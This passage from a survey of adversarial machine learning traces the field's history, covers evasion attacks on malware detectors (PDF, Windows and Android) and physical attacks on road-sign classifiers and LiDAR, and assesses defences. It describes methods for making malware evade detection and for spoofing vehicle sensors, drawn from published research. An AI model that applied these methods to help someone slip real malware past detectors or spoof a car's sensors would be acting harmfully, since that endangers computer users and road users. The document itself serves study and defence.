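Another problem with counting papers by search term is that the usual name of the subject changed. Security researchers were already writing about evasion attacks when Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for altered images. Carlini uses the two terms as synonyms in his reading list and his 2019 talk. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) likewise say that adversarial attacks are "also known as evasion attacks" in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, their review of 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data, such as credit records.

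A search for "evasion attack" alone would therefore miss many papers on image classifiers. A search for "adversarial" would return too many papers, including work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), most of which has nothing to do with attacks. A GAN trains one network to produce realistic images and a second to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that the number of papers on GANs increased every year from 2014 to 2019, so the word "adversarial" would have become more common in those years even without any research on evasion.

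The choice of database also affects the count. For *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) searched for "evasion attack", "adversarial attack", "poisoning attack" and several related terms. They limited the search mainly to peer-reviewed and archival sources published from 2002 to March 2026, and collected 437 candidates. Carlini's list is more than 30 times as long, although Tekeste and colleagues were choosing papers for a survey, not trying to count the whole field.

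### Burst detection

Researchers who study publication trends have a standard test for whether a keyword has suddenly become popular, published by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg in 2002. His algorithm assumes that a keyword is always in one of two states, normal or burst. In the normal state, each paper uses the keyword with probability p₀, the share of all papers over the whole period that use it. In the burst state, the probability is higher, p₁ = s·p₀, where s is often 2.

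If r of the d papers in a year use the keyword, the cost of assigning state i to that year is:

cost = −ln[ C(d, r) · pᵢ^r · (1 − pᵢ)^(d − r) ]

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing exactly r such papers in that state, and C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r papers from d. The less likely the year's figures are in a given state, the higher the cost. Each move from normal to burst adds a further cost of γ·ln n, where n is the number of years and a higher γ makes bursts harder to declare. Moving back adds no cost. The algorithm finds the sequence of states with the lowest total cost, and the weight of a burst is the cost it saves compared with staying in the normal state.

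Suppose a database adds 1,000 papers a year for five years, and a keyword appears in 2, 2, 2, 12 and 12 of them. The keyword's overall share is 0.6%, so with s = 2 the burst probability is 1.2%. The burst state raises the log-likelihood by about 2.3 in each of the last two years, or 4.7 in total. With γ = 1, the penalty for entering that state is ln 5, or 1.6, so the algorithm reports a burst with a weight of 4.7. If the database had instead added 6,000 papers in each of the last two years, the keyword's share would have stayed at 0.2%, and the algorithm would have found no burst.

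This makes the test well suited to separating the rise of adversarial examples from the general growth of machine learning. No published study seems to have applied it to the terms "evasion attack" or "adversarial example". *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) used the test on words in titles and abstracts, with γ = 1 and a scaling of 2, but covers a much broader field.

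The closest test is by Vasan and West (2018), in *Measuring scientific buzz*. They applied Kleinberg's burst-detection algorithm to the 2,770 keywords that appeared in at least 20 AI papers published from 1990 to 2016 and indexed in Web of Science. The strongest burst by far was "neural networks", from 1991 to 2000. There were no powerful bursts from 2005 to 2012, and the later bursts they name include "sparse representation" and "particle swarm optimization".

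They mention no term for evasion attacks among the bursts. This is weak evidence about the surge, because their data end just as Zhang's counts start to rise. The study also leaves out preprints, and many papers on adversarial examples appeared first on arXiv.

Paracha and Arshad (2024), in *A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning*, use Scopus data from a better period, 2000 to 2023. They analyse keywords and find that adversarial attacks most often concern deep learning and computer vision, but they mention no burst test in their summary. They also report 40% more publications in 2021–2022 than in 2020–2022. The two periods overlap, so it is unclear what this figure measures.

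### Did the field begin in 2014?

Biggio and Roli call 2014 the wrong start date for adversarial machine learning and say the mistake had spread through papers on both security and computer vision. They trace the field to attacks on spam filters in 2004 and 2005, and mention earlier work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints.

By 2014 the field also had regular meetings. NIPS (now NeurIPS), a major machine-learning conference, held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007, and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed. In 2013, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, to discuss machine learning for computer security. AISec, a workshop on AI and security, met for the tenth time in 2017.

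Biggio and Roli also complain that researchers working on deep networks kept rediscovering known results. The surrogate attack on PDF detectors, for example, came out in 2013, a few months before Szegedy and colleagues reported that adversarial examples transfer between deep networks. Biggio and Roli had contributed to the earlier work, so they had an interest in seeing it recognised, but the papers and workshops they cite are on public record. Tekeste and colleagues repeated the correction in 2026, citing the same events.

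Many accounts still begin with deep networks. The IEEE's topic page on adversarial machine learning credits Szegedy and colleagues with establishing the field's central observation in 2013. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* also dates the problem to 2013, though it refers specifically to deep learning.

The case for 2014 as a turning point is that attention to the subject increased from then, which critics of that date largely accept. Biggio and Roli write that the subject has received considerable attention since 2014. Tekeste and colleagues say that researchers across computing recognised it from 2014 onwards.

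The available counts understate the early work. Zhang's chart starts in 2010, after the first spam-filter papers and the NIPS workshop. Counts of arXiv papers miss conference papers that never appeared there and misdate those that appeared there late. Biggio and colleagues presented their gradient attack at a conference in 2013 but did not post the paper on arXiv until 2017, so a count by arXiv date places it more than three years after the paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

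These gaps are too small to account for the surge. The early field could support a yearly workshop, and the recent one produces more than 200 arXiv papers a month, though some concern other attacks. The growth started after 2014. The numbers in Zhang's sample stay low through about 2015, and *SoK* found no paper on AI security in autonomous driving before 2017. The counts therefore fit a field that began around 2004, gained a much wider audience after 2014, and started to grow rapidly about two years later.

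## Malware detectors: from altered feature vectors to working files

Pierazzi and colleagues noted in their study of Android apps that only about 40 of the more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years focused on malware. Many of the malware papers altered only feature vectors and never produced a file.

Malware authors have the clearest motive for evasion because they profit from every file that a detector lets through, whereas an attacker gains nothing by getting an image classifier to call a panda a gibbon. Evading a malware detector is also harder than fooling an image classifier, because changing a few bytes can crash a program, while a photograph with slightly altered pixels still opens and shows the same thing. The altered program must also still do what its author wants, such as steal passwords.

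Most of the detectors that researchers have attacked are static, meaning they compute features from a file without running it. This is fast, but the features often describe how a file is put together and give little information about what it does.

### An attack on a service that was already online

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) attacked PDFrate, a research service that estimated how likely an uploaded PDF was to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree tested a series of the file's features and voted for a label, and the score was the share of trees that voted "malicious". The trees drew on 202 features, such as the file's size and the length of the author's name, and PDFrate's designers had described 135 of them.

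PDFrate searched a file's raw bytes for patterns and did not interpret the file as a PDF reader would, so Šrndić and Laskov could insert content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts. They could freely set roughly a sixth of the features and could only increase another sixth. The features also depended on one another. For example, a longer author name makes the file larger, which changes the features that record where certain objects sit in the file.

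All the simulated attackers knew the features. Some also had the training data, which was partly public, knew the type of classifier, or both. They either copied the feature values of harmless files or trained a surrogate classifier and attacked that. Šrndić and Laskov tried these attacks on 100 malicious files that PDFrate had scored at almost 100%. The least informed attacker lowered the median score to about 33%, and an attacker who knew everything except the trained model lowered it to about 28%. At a threshold of 50%, PDFrate would have classified at least half of the files as harmless in both cases. Having the training data and knowing the type of classifier therefore helped little if an attacker already knew the features.

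PDFrate's designers had proposed defending it by adding a few examples of the expected attack to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked against that exact attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against any other. Mądry and colleagues later found the same weakness in image classifiers trained on a single-step attack.

### Checking that the file still does harm

Other early attacks on PDF detectors had only added content, because deleting something might break the exploit. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, argue that this restriction made detectors look safer than they were. Their attack could also delete and replace parts of a file. Many of the resulting files no longer worked, so Xu and colleagues opened each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to check whether it still showed the original's malicious network behaviour.

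The attack used genetic programming, a search method modelled on natural selection. A program made many random variants of a malicious file and had the detector score each one. It discarded variants that a sandbox showed to be broken, kept the most promising ones and changed them again. The search ended when a variant passed the detector and still behaved maliciously in the sandbox. Sequences of changes that worked on one file often worked on others, so the program stored them and tried them first.

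The attack produced evasive versions of all 500 malicious files against two detectors: a copy of PDFrate built from its 135 documented features, and Hidost, the nonlinear PDF detector from 2013 that had seemed almost impossible to evade.

The result depends on conditions that favoured the attacker, who saw the detector's exact score for each variant and could submit as many variants as the search needed, while the detector never changed. Xu and colleagues also excluded malicious files that their software could not take apart and reassemble without breaking them. Even so, the evasive files showed that both detectors relied heavily on features an attacker can change without affecting the malicious behaviour. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that one such feature was whether the file contained font objects.

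### Android apps and Windows programs

Grosse and colleagues (2017) applied evasion attacks to Android malware. They added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, and changed at most 20 features per app. They left the malicious code unchanged, so the app kept working. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could easily find and remove such entries, because the app declares permissions it never uses or refers to code that doesn't exist.

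On Windows, researchers also attacked detectors without hand-chosen features, such as MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. In his 2025 talk, Biggio describes how he, Kolosnjaji and other colleagues evaded MalConv in 2018 by adding a small number of bytes to the end of a program. The program never uses these bytes, so it behaves as before.

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, to evade a malware detector built from decision trees. The attacking program chose from a list of changes meant to leave a Windows program working, and its only feedback was whether the detector still flagged the result. Over many attempts, it learned which sequences of changes tended to succeed. They reported that the success rate depended strongly on the dataset.

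In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber published a bypass of Cylance's commercial antivirus software. Its researchers had found that Cylance's model was strongly biased in favour of a particular video game. When they added text from that game to malicious files, the software classified most of them as harmless. Skylight reported success with all ten of the most common malware samples for May 2019 and with almost 90% of a larger set of 384. Cylance replied that the technique bypassed only one component of its product, and only in certain circumstances, and said it was correcting the problem. The bypass resembles the good word attack on spam filters more than the gradient attacks on image classifiers, because Skylight's researchers studied the product to find text that biased it towards a harmless verdict, then added the same text to every file.

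In 2021, Biggio, Demetrio and others published an attack that used a genetic search to choose pieces of harmless programs to insert into malware, with a penalty for making the file larger. Biggio reports that it evaded some other commercial products on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus programs.

### What a realistic change has to satisfy

These studies are hard to compare, because each had its own idea of a realistic change. Pierazzi and colleagues proposed four constraints that any problem-space attack should state:

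- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. An attacker may be able to add code to a program, for example, but not remove any.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object must still do whatever the attacker needs it to do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice the attacker chooses a set of tests that the altered program must pass.
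- Plausibility means that the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change must survive any clean-up that takes place before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

The table describes three of the attacks in terms of these constraints. It follows a comparison by Pierazzi and colleagues, whose own attack on Android detectors is the third.

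| Constraint | Genetic search on PDFs | Bytes added to Windows programs | Code added to Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Add or remove parts of the file's structure | Add bytes at the end | Add code from harmless apps |
| Preserved semantics | Network behaviour checked in a sandbox | Original code untouched | Added code never runs |
| Plausibility | A PDF reader can open the file | Not considered | Real code, and the app installs and starts |
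| Robustness to preprocessing | Fails if the defender drops features such as fonts | Fails if the defender strips redundant bytes | Survives removal of redundant code |

A feature-space attack can produce a vector that evades the detector but matches no real file, because code that adds the features an attacker wants also adds others. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If x is the app's original feature vector, δ the calculated change and η the side effects, the detector receives x + δ + η.

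For example, a detector might flag any app that scores above 0, and the original app might score 1.5. The calculated change lowers the score by 2.0, to −0.5, and the attack appears to work. If the side effects then add 0.7, the real app scores 0.2 and the detector flags it. The attacker often cannot predict these side effects, because the same piece of code can have different ones in different apps. Aiming for a score far below the threshold leaves some margin for side effects that raise the score.

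Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can produce an actual input for every permitted combination of feature values. An attacker who uploads an image can do this.

### Thousands of working Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack that meets all four constraints. They took pieces of code from harmless apps, along with whatever each piece needs to work, and estimated in advance which features each would add, including side effects. For each malicious app, their program chose the pieces that would lower the score most, inserted them so that they would never run, and checked the finished app against the detector again. To avoid suspicion, it excluded any piece that would add more than one new permission or any permission that Android classes as dangerous.

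The data consisted of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious. The attacker had full knowledge of DREBIN, which had correctly flagged 5,330 of the malicious test apps. Excluding apps on which the code-editing software crashed, the attack produced an evasive version of every app. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app, and the altered apps mostly stayed within the normal range of harmless apps on measures such as size.

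Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone, which showed that the changes caused no obvious damage. They did not test every function of every app. The main reason to think the malicious behaviour survived is that the attack is designed to delete nothing and to add only code that never runs.

### Defences and what they cost

The same experiment included Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that Biggio helped to develop to resist evasion. It limits how large any single feature's weight can be. If an app scores 3 and the strongest harmless features each have a weight of −1, adding three of them brings the score to 0. With weights limited to 0.25, the attacker needs at least twelve to offset the same score. Pierazzi and colleagues used the 0.25 limit, which was chosen so that the detector would lose no more than 2% of its AUC in the absence of attacks.

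Sec-SVM made the attacker change more features, as intended, but the attack still succeeded on every app that the software could process. The altered apps looked much like those that had evaded ordinary DREBIN. Inserting one piece of code can add many features at once, so changing 50 features may take hardly more effort than changing 20. Sec-SVM's designers had measured its strength by the number of features an attacker had to change, and Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that this measure overestimated its strength.

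A monotonic classifier rules out this kind of attack altogether. Its score can never fall when an app gains a feature:

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ has all the features of x, and perhaps others

A monotonic linear detector gives no feature a negative weight, so adding harmless code can't help the attacker. But it also can't count evidence of legitimacy in a file's favour. A backup program that reads every file on a disk may look suspicious, and nothing else about it can lower its score. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Incer and colleagues in which monotonic classifiers for Windows malware had many false positives and an average reduction in detection rate of 13%. Choosing suitable features by hand also took a long time.

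The guarantee covers only additions, so a monotonic classifier's score can still fall when a feature is removed. The PDF search of Xu and colleagues could delete content as well as add it. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest another way around the guarantee, though they had not tested it. An attacker could add a small amount of malicious code to a harmless app, instead of adding harmless code to malware.

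A defender can also rely on features that malware needs to work. Tong and colleagues (2019) call these conserved features, because changing them alone disables the malicious function. They studied PDF detectors that use a file's structure, such as Hidost, and found that training them against feature-space attacks gave limited protection against attacks that produce real files. Taking conserved features into account made the detectors considerably more robust. However, the defender must first work out which features are conserved, and a different kind of exploit may not need the same ones.

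### An attacker that learns from labels alone

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) returned to reinforcement learning in the largest study so far of problem-space evasion on Android. Most earlier Android attacks ran a new search for each app, guided by the detector's score. REPLICANT instead trains a general policy on a surrogate. At each step, the policy either adds another piece of harmless code or submits the app to the target, which returns only "malicious" or "harmless". During training, success brings a large reward, while each change and each failed submission subtracts one point, so the policy learns to limit both.

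McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained seven types of detector on three feature sets and two training periods, for 42 combinations. Each served as both surrogate and target, giving 1,764 pairs. Every attack could use the same pieces of code and make at most 20 queries per app. The comparison included Pierazzi and colleagues' APG, the more recent AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid, and a version of REPLICANT that chose its actions at random.

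| Attack | Success, matching surrogate | Success, all pairs | Average queries, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

In the first column of results, the surrogate had the same design, features and training period as the target, but different training apps. The second column includes surrogates that differed in any or all of these respects.

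Choosing harmless code at random worked about as well as two of the published attacks, so much of their success under these conditions must come from the supply of harmless code rather than from how they choose from it. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages the older attacks, which were designed to use scores and here had to get them from the surrogate instead of the target.

REPLICANT's learned policy also transferred better than finished apps did. When McFadden and colleagues used the policy to evade a surrogate and sent the resulting apps to the target, 43.3% evaded detection. When the policy interacted with the target directly, 78.8% did, and this approach overtook the first within three queries on average. This is a problem for defenders who rely on attackers having a poor copy of their model, although a limit of two or three queries would remove most of the advantage.

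McFadden and colleagues ran their evaluation on feature vectors. They knew the effect of each piece of code in advance and added those effects together, so every step corresponds to a change that someone could make. Pierazzi and colleagues built the finished apps, and they warn that combining code can produce features that neither part had alone. Success rates for working apps might therefore differ somewhat from those measured on feature vectors.

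### Adversarial training with realisable changes

Adversarial training for malware detectors should use altered examples that an attacker could really produce. McFadden and colleagues trained a new REPLICANT attacker against a detector, added the evasive examples it found to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated this 15 times. For comparison, they did the same with APG. In these tests, the attackers had full access to the detector and its scores.

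Detectors trained against REPLICANT let through, on average, 9.9% of REPLICANT's altered malware and 16.3% of APG's. Those trained against APG let through 35.6% of APG's and 62.4% of REPLICANT's. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training examples. APG always picks the pieces with the largest effect, so the detector trains on the same few repeatedly, whereas REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns. Results varied widely between detectors. After training against REPLICANT, one neural network still missed 51.2% of APG's malware, while a random forest missed only 3.7%.

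The training made the detectors less accurate on unaltered apps. McFadden and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, which is 100 if a detector flags all the malware and nothing else. The average F1 in the first month after training fell from 80.4 to 74.8. The random forest lost 1.5 points, while Sec-SVM lost almost 18.

A more serious weakness appeared when the attacker had harmless code that the defender had not used in training. McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with only half of the pieces of harmless code. REPLICANT then succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker was limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when the attacker could use all the pieces. The detectors had apparently learned to discount particular pieces of code but gained little resistance to added harmless code in general. A real attacker can take code from any app in an app store, so the defender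 would have to keep collecting new pieces and retraining.

### Detectors that age

Defenders have to retrain in any case, because new malware and legitimate apps gradually diverge from the training data, which researchers call drift. The usual remedy is active learning, in which analysts label the files that the detector classifies with the least confidence and add them to the training data. McFadden and colleagues tested how active learning interacts with adversarial training over three years, with 400 newly labelled apps a month.

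| Detector | F1 over three years | Success of white-box attack | Success of label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Active learning with new adversarial examples in every update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

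Ordinary updates reduced the protection because they contained no adversarial examples. Adding some to each update restored it with almost no loss in F1.

The low attack rates in this table make the detectors look more robust than they are, because the attackers learned their policies at the start and never adapted to the retrained detectors. In the earlier experiment, where a new attacker trained against each hardened detector, the success rate was 9.9% rather than 0.1%. Drift was also a serious problem, and even the best of these detectors had an F1 below 50 over the three years.

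Some systems have a second model that detects drift and sends unusual files to an analyst, so malware has to evade both the classifier and the drift detector. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on both together. Their attacker knew a tenth of the training data, built surrogate models from it and calculated one set of changes to apply to all malware. The analyst examined the 500 most unusual files each month, or 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android files.

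Against the classifier alone, larger changes generally worked better. On the Android data, the success rate rose from 72.1% with 50 changed features to 98.9% with 500. On the Windows data, where the attacker could alter only 17 of 2,381 features, it rose from 77.7% to 100% as the permitted change grew.

Larger changes to a malicious file could lower the attack's success rate if a drift detector called CADE is in place. CADE represents each file as a point and compares its distance from the centre of each class with the typical distance for that class. Suppose harmless files usually lie at a distance of 1 from their centre. A small change might bring a malicious file to a distance of 1.2, where it looks like an ordinary harmless file. A larger change might carry it past the harmless files to a distance of 4. The classifier would then be even more confident that the file is harmless, but CADE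 would send it to an analyst because it is unusually far from the centre of every class.

A second drift detector, Transcendent, did not have this effect in the same way. It measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the two classes, so a file far on the harmless side looks typical even if it is unusual in other ways.

CADE's advantage may not hold against a better attack. Yang and colleagues optimised each set of changes against a surrogate of either the classifier or CADE's network, whereas an adaptive attacker would optimise against both at once. An attacker could also stop at the smaller change. The attacks altered feature vectors, and for the Android data they assumed that an attacker could freely add any of 16,978 features. In a working app, the side effects of adding those features could make the file more or less unusual by CADE's measure.

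## Cyber-physical systems: road signs, vehicle sensors and industrial plants

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot control exactly what a car's camera records, whereas one who modifies an Android app decides exactly which file the detector receives. A sign that is 120 pixels wide at 5 metres is only 15 pixels wide at 40 metres, so the camera loses the finer details of any pattern on it. The pattern looks narrower from the side, and sun or shade changes its brightness. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and cameras add noise.

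### Printed photographs and spectacle frames

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether the small changes that fool image classifiers still work when the images are viewed through a camera. They printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped out each picture automatically. They then ran Inception v3, the classifier the changes were meant to fool, on the crops.

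The table shows results for the largest allowed change, 16 brightness steps per pixel. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that were no longer misclassified after being printed and photographed.

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
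| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

In these tests, accuracy on photographs of unaltered images was 71% to 80%. The attack that worked best on digital files was the least effective after its images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps rely on finely tuned patterns, which printing and photographing easily destroy. In separate simulations, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the adversarial examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of those made with many steps.

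The changes also fooled a phone app whose model the attack had not used. But the researchers took all their photographs in normal indoor light with the camera pointing almost straight at the page. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* objects that the method seems to work only in such limited settings.

The attack did not account for the printer or the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and found that printing destroyed the effect of ordinary attacks, including projected gradient descent. It then included the printer and camera in the attack, leaving them out only when computing the gradient, as researchers had done in 2018 to break gradient-hiding filters. This reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases, although the limit on pixel changes was still between 2 and 16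 brightness steps.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues designed an attack for the physical world from the start. They printed patterns on spectacle frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. The attack could change only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount. They searched for one pattern that worked across a set of photographs of the wearer, so the attack did not depend on one exact pose.

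They also avoided colours that a printer cannot produce, by adding a penalty called the non-printability score:

score = sum over colours p̂ in the pattern of [ product of |p̂ − p| over all printable colours p ]

A colour in the pattern adds nothing to the penalty if it matches any printable colour, because one factor in its product is then zero. The photographs showed faces from the front, at a steady distance and in steady light, whereas the angle, distance and light all vary as a car approaches a road sign.

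### The dispute of 2017

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that movement would protect self-driving cars from altered stop signs. A car sees a sign from many distances as it approaches, so if the alteration fools the car's software at only a few of them, a majority vote over the video frames will still give the right answer.

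The researchers tested this with YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in images. They altered photographs of stop signs in three ways, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign.

| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
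| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks worked fairly well close up, but none had an effect at the greater distance. Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one case, the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others.

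Lu and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their title suggests. At 1.5 metres the YOLO detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so an attack had few correct detections to prevent. They also concede that their attack wasted effort on parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. Distance did not always help the defender either. When they used the fast gradient sign method to alter signs to fool a separate sign classifier, YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres. These changes were coarser, so they were easier to see from far away.

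Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could make a sign that fools a network under most viewing conditions. They wrote that if no one could, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues responded the same month with *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which included the changing view in the attacker's optimisation problem. They called this method expectation over transformation. The first version of the paper dealt with flat images, and a later one added solid objects.

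Let T be a range of transformations, such as rotations, changes of scale and changes of light, and let t be one drawn from it at random. To make a classifier give the label y_t, the attacker solves:

maximise the average over t of log P(y_t | t(x′)), with the average over t of D(t(x′), t(x)) below ε

The attacker judges a change by its average effect across many views, and measures the size of the change in the input the classifier receives. At each step, the program draws a new set of random transformations, computes the gradient for each and uses the average gradient to update the change.

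Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 99% from one distance but only 5% from two others, while a second pattern gives it 60% from all three. The logarithm of the probability, averaged over the three distances, is about −2.0 for the first pattern and −0.5 for the second. An attack that maximizes this average therefore selects the second pattern, whereas an attack designed for the first distance alone would select the first.

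For solid objects, the attacker controls the surface colours, and the classifier receives a picture of the object from some angle. For a fixed angle, distance and light, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. The researchers also included the printer's colour errors among the transformations, because those errors varied from print to print.

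Researchers 3D-printed two objects, randomly chose a wrong label for each as the attack's target, and photographed each one 100 times from many angles. Inception v3 recognised unaltered copies every time.

| Object | Chosen wrong label | Given that label | Given another wrong label | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

In simulation, the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen wrong label in an average of 83.4% of views for 200 altered objects and 96.4% for 1,000 altered flat images. Athalye and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a practical concern for real-world systems.

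The 3D-printed turtle showed that an object can fool a classifier from almost any angle, but it did not fully settle whether such attacks would work against cars. The training views of the 3D-printed objects varied in distance by only 20%, from 2.5 to 3.0 units. If a car's camera first captures a sign at 40 metres and passes it at 5, the distance changes by a factor of eight. A wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object. The attack also assumed full knowledge of the classifier, Inception v3, which does not have to locate an object in a street scene before labelling it.

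### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked real road signs at realistic distances. They combined computer-generated changes of view with photographs of signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, because simulation may miss some physical effects. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), solves:

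minimise λ·‖M·δ‖ + non-printability score + average over i of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), target label)

Here xᵢ is one of the photographs, δ is the change, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the change to fit the sign in that photograph. The mask M is 1 where the attacker may put a sticker and 0 elsewhere. To find good places for the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that concentrates the change in a few areas. They then shaped the mask around those areas so that the stickers resembled graffiti.

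Eykholt et al. (2018) built two classifiers, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN mainly for German ones, and tried to make each classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In the laboratory test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by test, they filmed it with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

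| Change to the sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling words of graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

An attack counted as successful if the classifier chose the speed limit the attacker intended. The classifier was wrong on most frames as the car approached, so a majority vote across frames would also have failed. This contradicts the prediction that movement would protect the car.

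But the researchers had cropped each image by hand, so the classifier received a neatly framed sign. When they used partly random crops with the black and white stickers, the success rate fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. The stickers still made LISA-CNN give some wrong answer 90% of the time and GTSRB-CNN every time. As in the turtle experiment, the attackers knew everything about the classifiers.

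A car's software has to find the sign itself, and the dispute moved to whether the stickers still worked in that case. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* replied that they did not work on common detectors. Detectors examine many overlapping regions of a picture and frame each object only roughly, which could easily disrupt a carefully aligned pattern.

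In December 2017, three of the four researchers who had said two months earlier that there was no need to worry published an attack on two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reports that the attack also worked with physical objects, although it needed large changes. Eykholt and colleagues extended RP2 to YOLO at about the same time.

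Some later attacks left the sign unchanged. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with a pattern of dots that is placed on the camera, so it affects every image the camera takes. However, the attacker needs access to the victim's car, which an attack on a road sign does not require.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) returns to the idea of comparing frames and proposes an alarm that goes off when a detector's results for two video frames are inconsistent. Such a check cannot detect a pattern that causes the same mistake in every frame. The same paper finds that tracking objects from frame to frame makes attacks harder, but that carefully designed attacks still succeed.

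### False echoes in laser sensors

Many self-driving cars also use LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo that returns after 67 nanoseconds comes from a surface 10 metres away. An attacker by the road can detect the pulses and fire a laser back after a chosen delay, so the sensor records points where there is nothing.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used fake LiDAR points to make Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, detect an obstacle just ahead. Apollo's neural network did not detect an object when the points were added without a plan. The researchers then modelled which points a spoofing laser could produce and searched for an arrangement that the network would detect as an obstacle. A gradient search alone often got stuck, so they started it from many sampled positions,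 which raised the success rate to about 75%. In simulation, a fake obstacle could cause sudden braking or keep a car waiting at a traffic light.

A fake car made of a few LiDAR points does not block the laser as a real car would. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that several detection networks ignored this difference. Their attack needed no access to the networks and succeeded about 80% of the time. They then added a check for echoes from inside and behind each supposed object, which reduced the success rate to 5.5%. To pass this check, an attacker would have to suppress real echoes as well as add false ones.

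### Do the attacks work on production cars?

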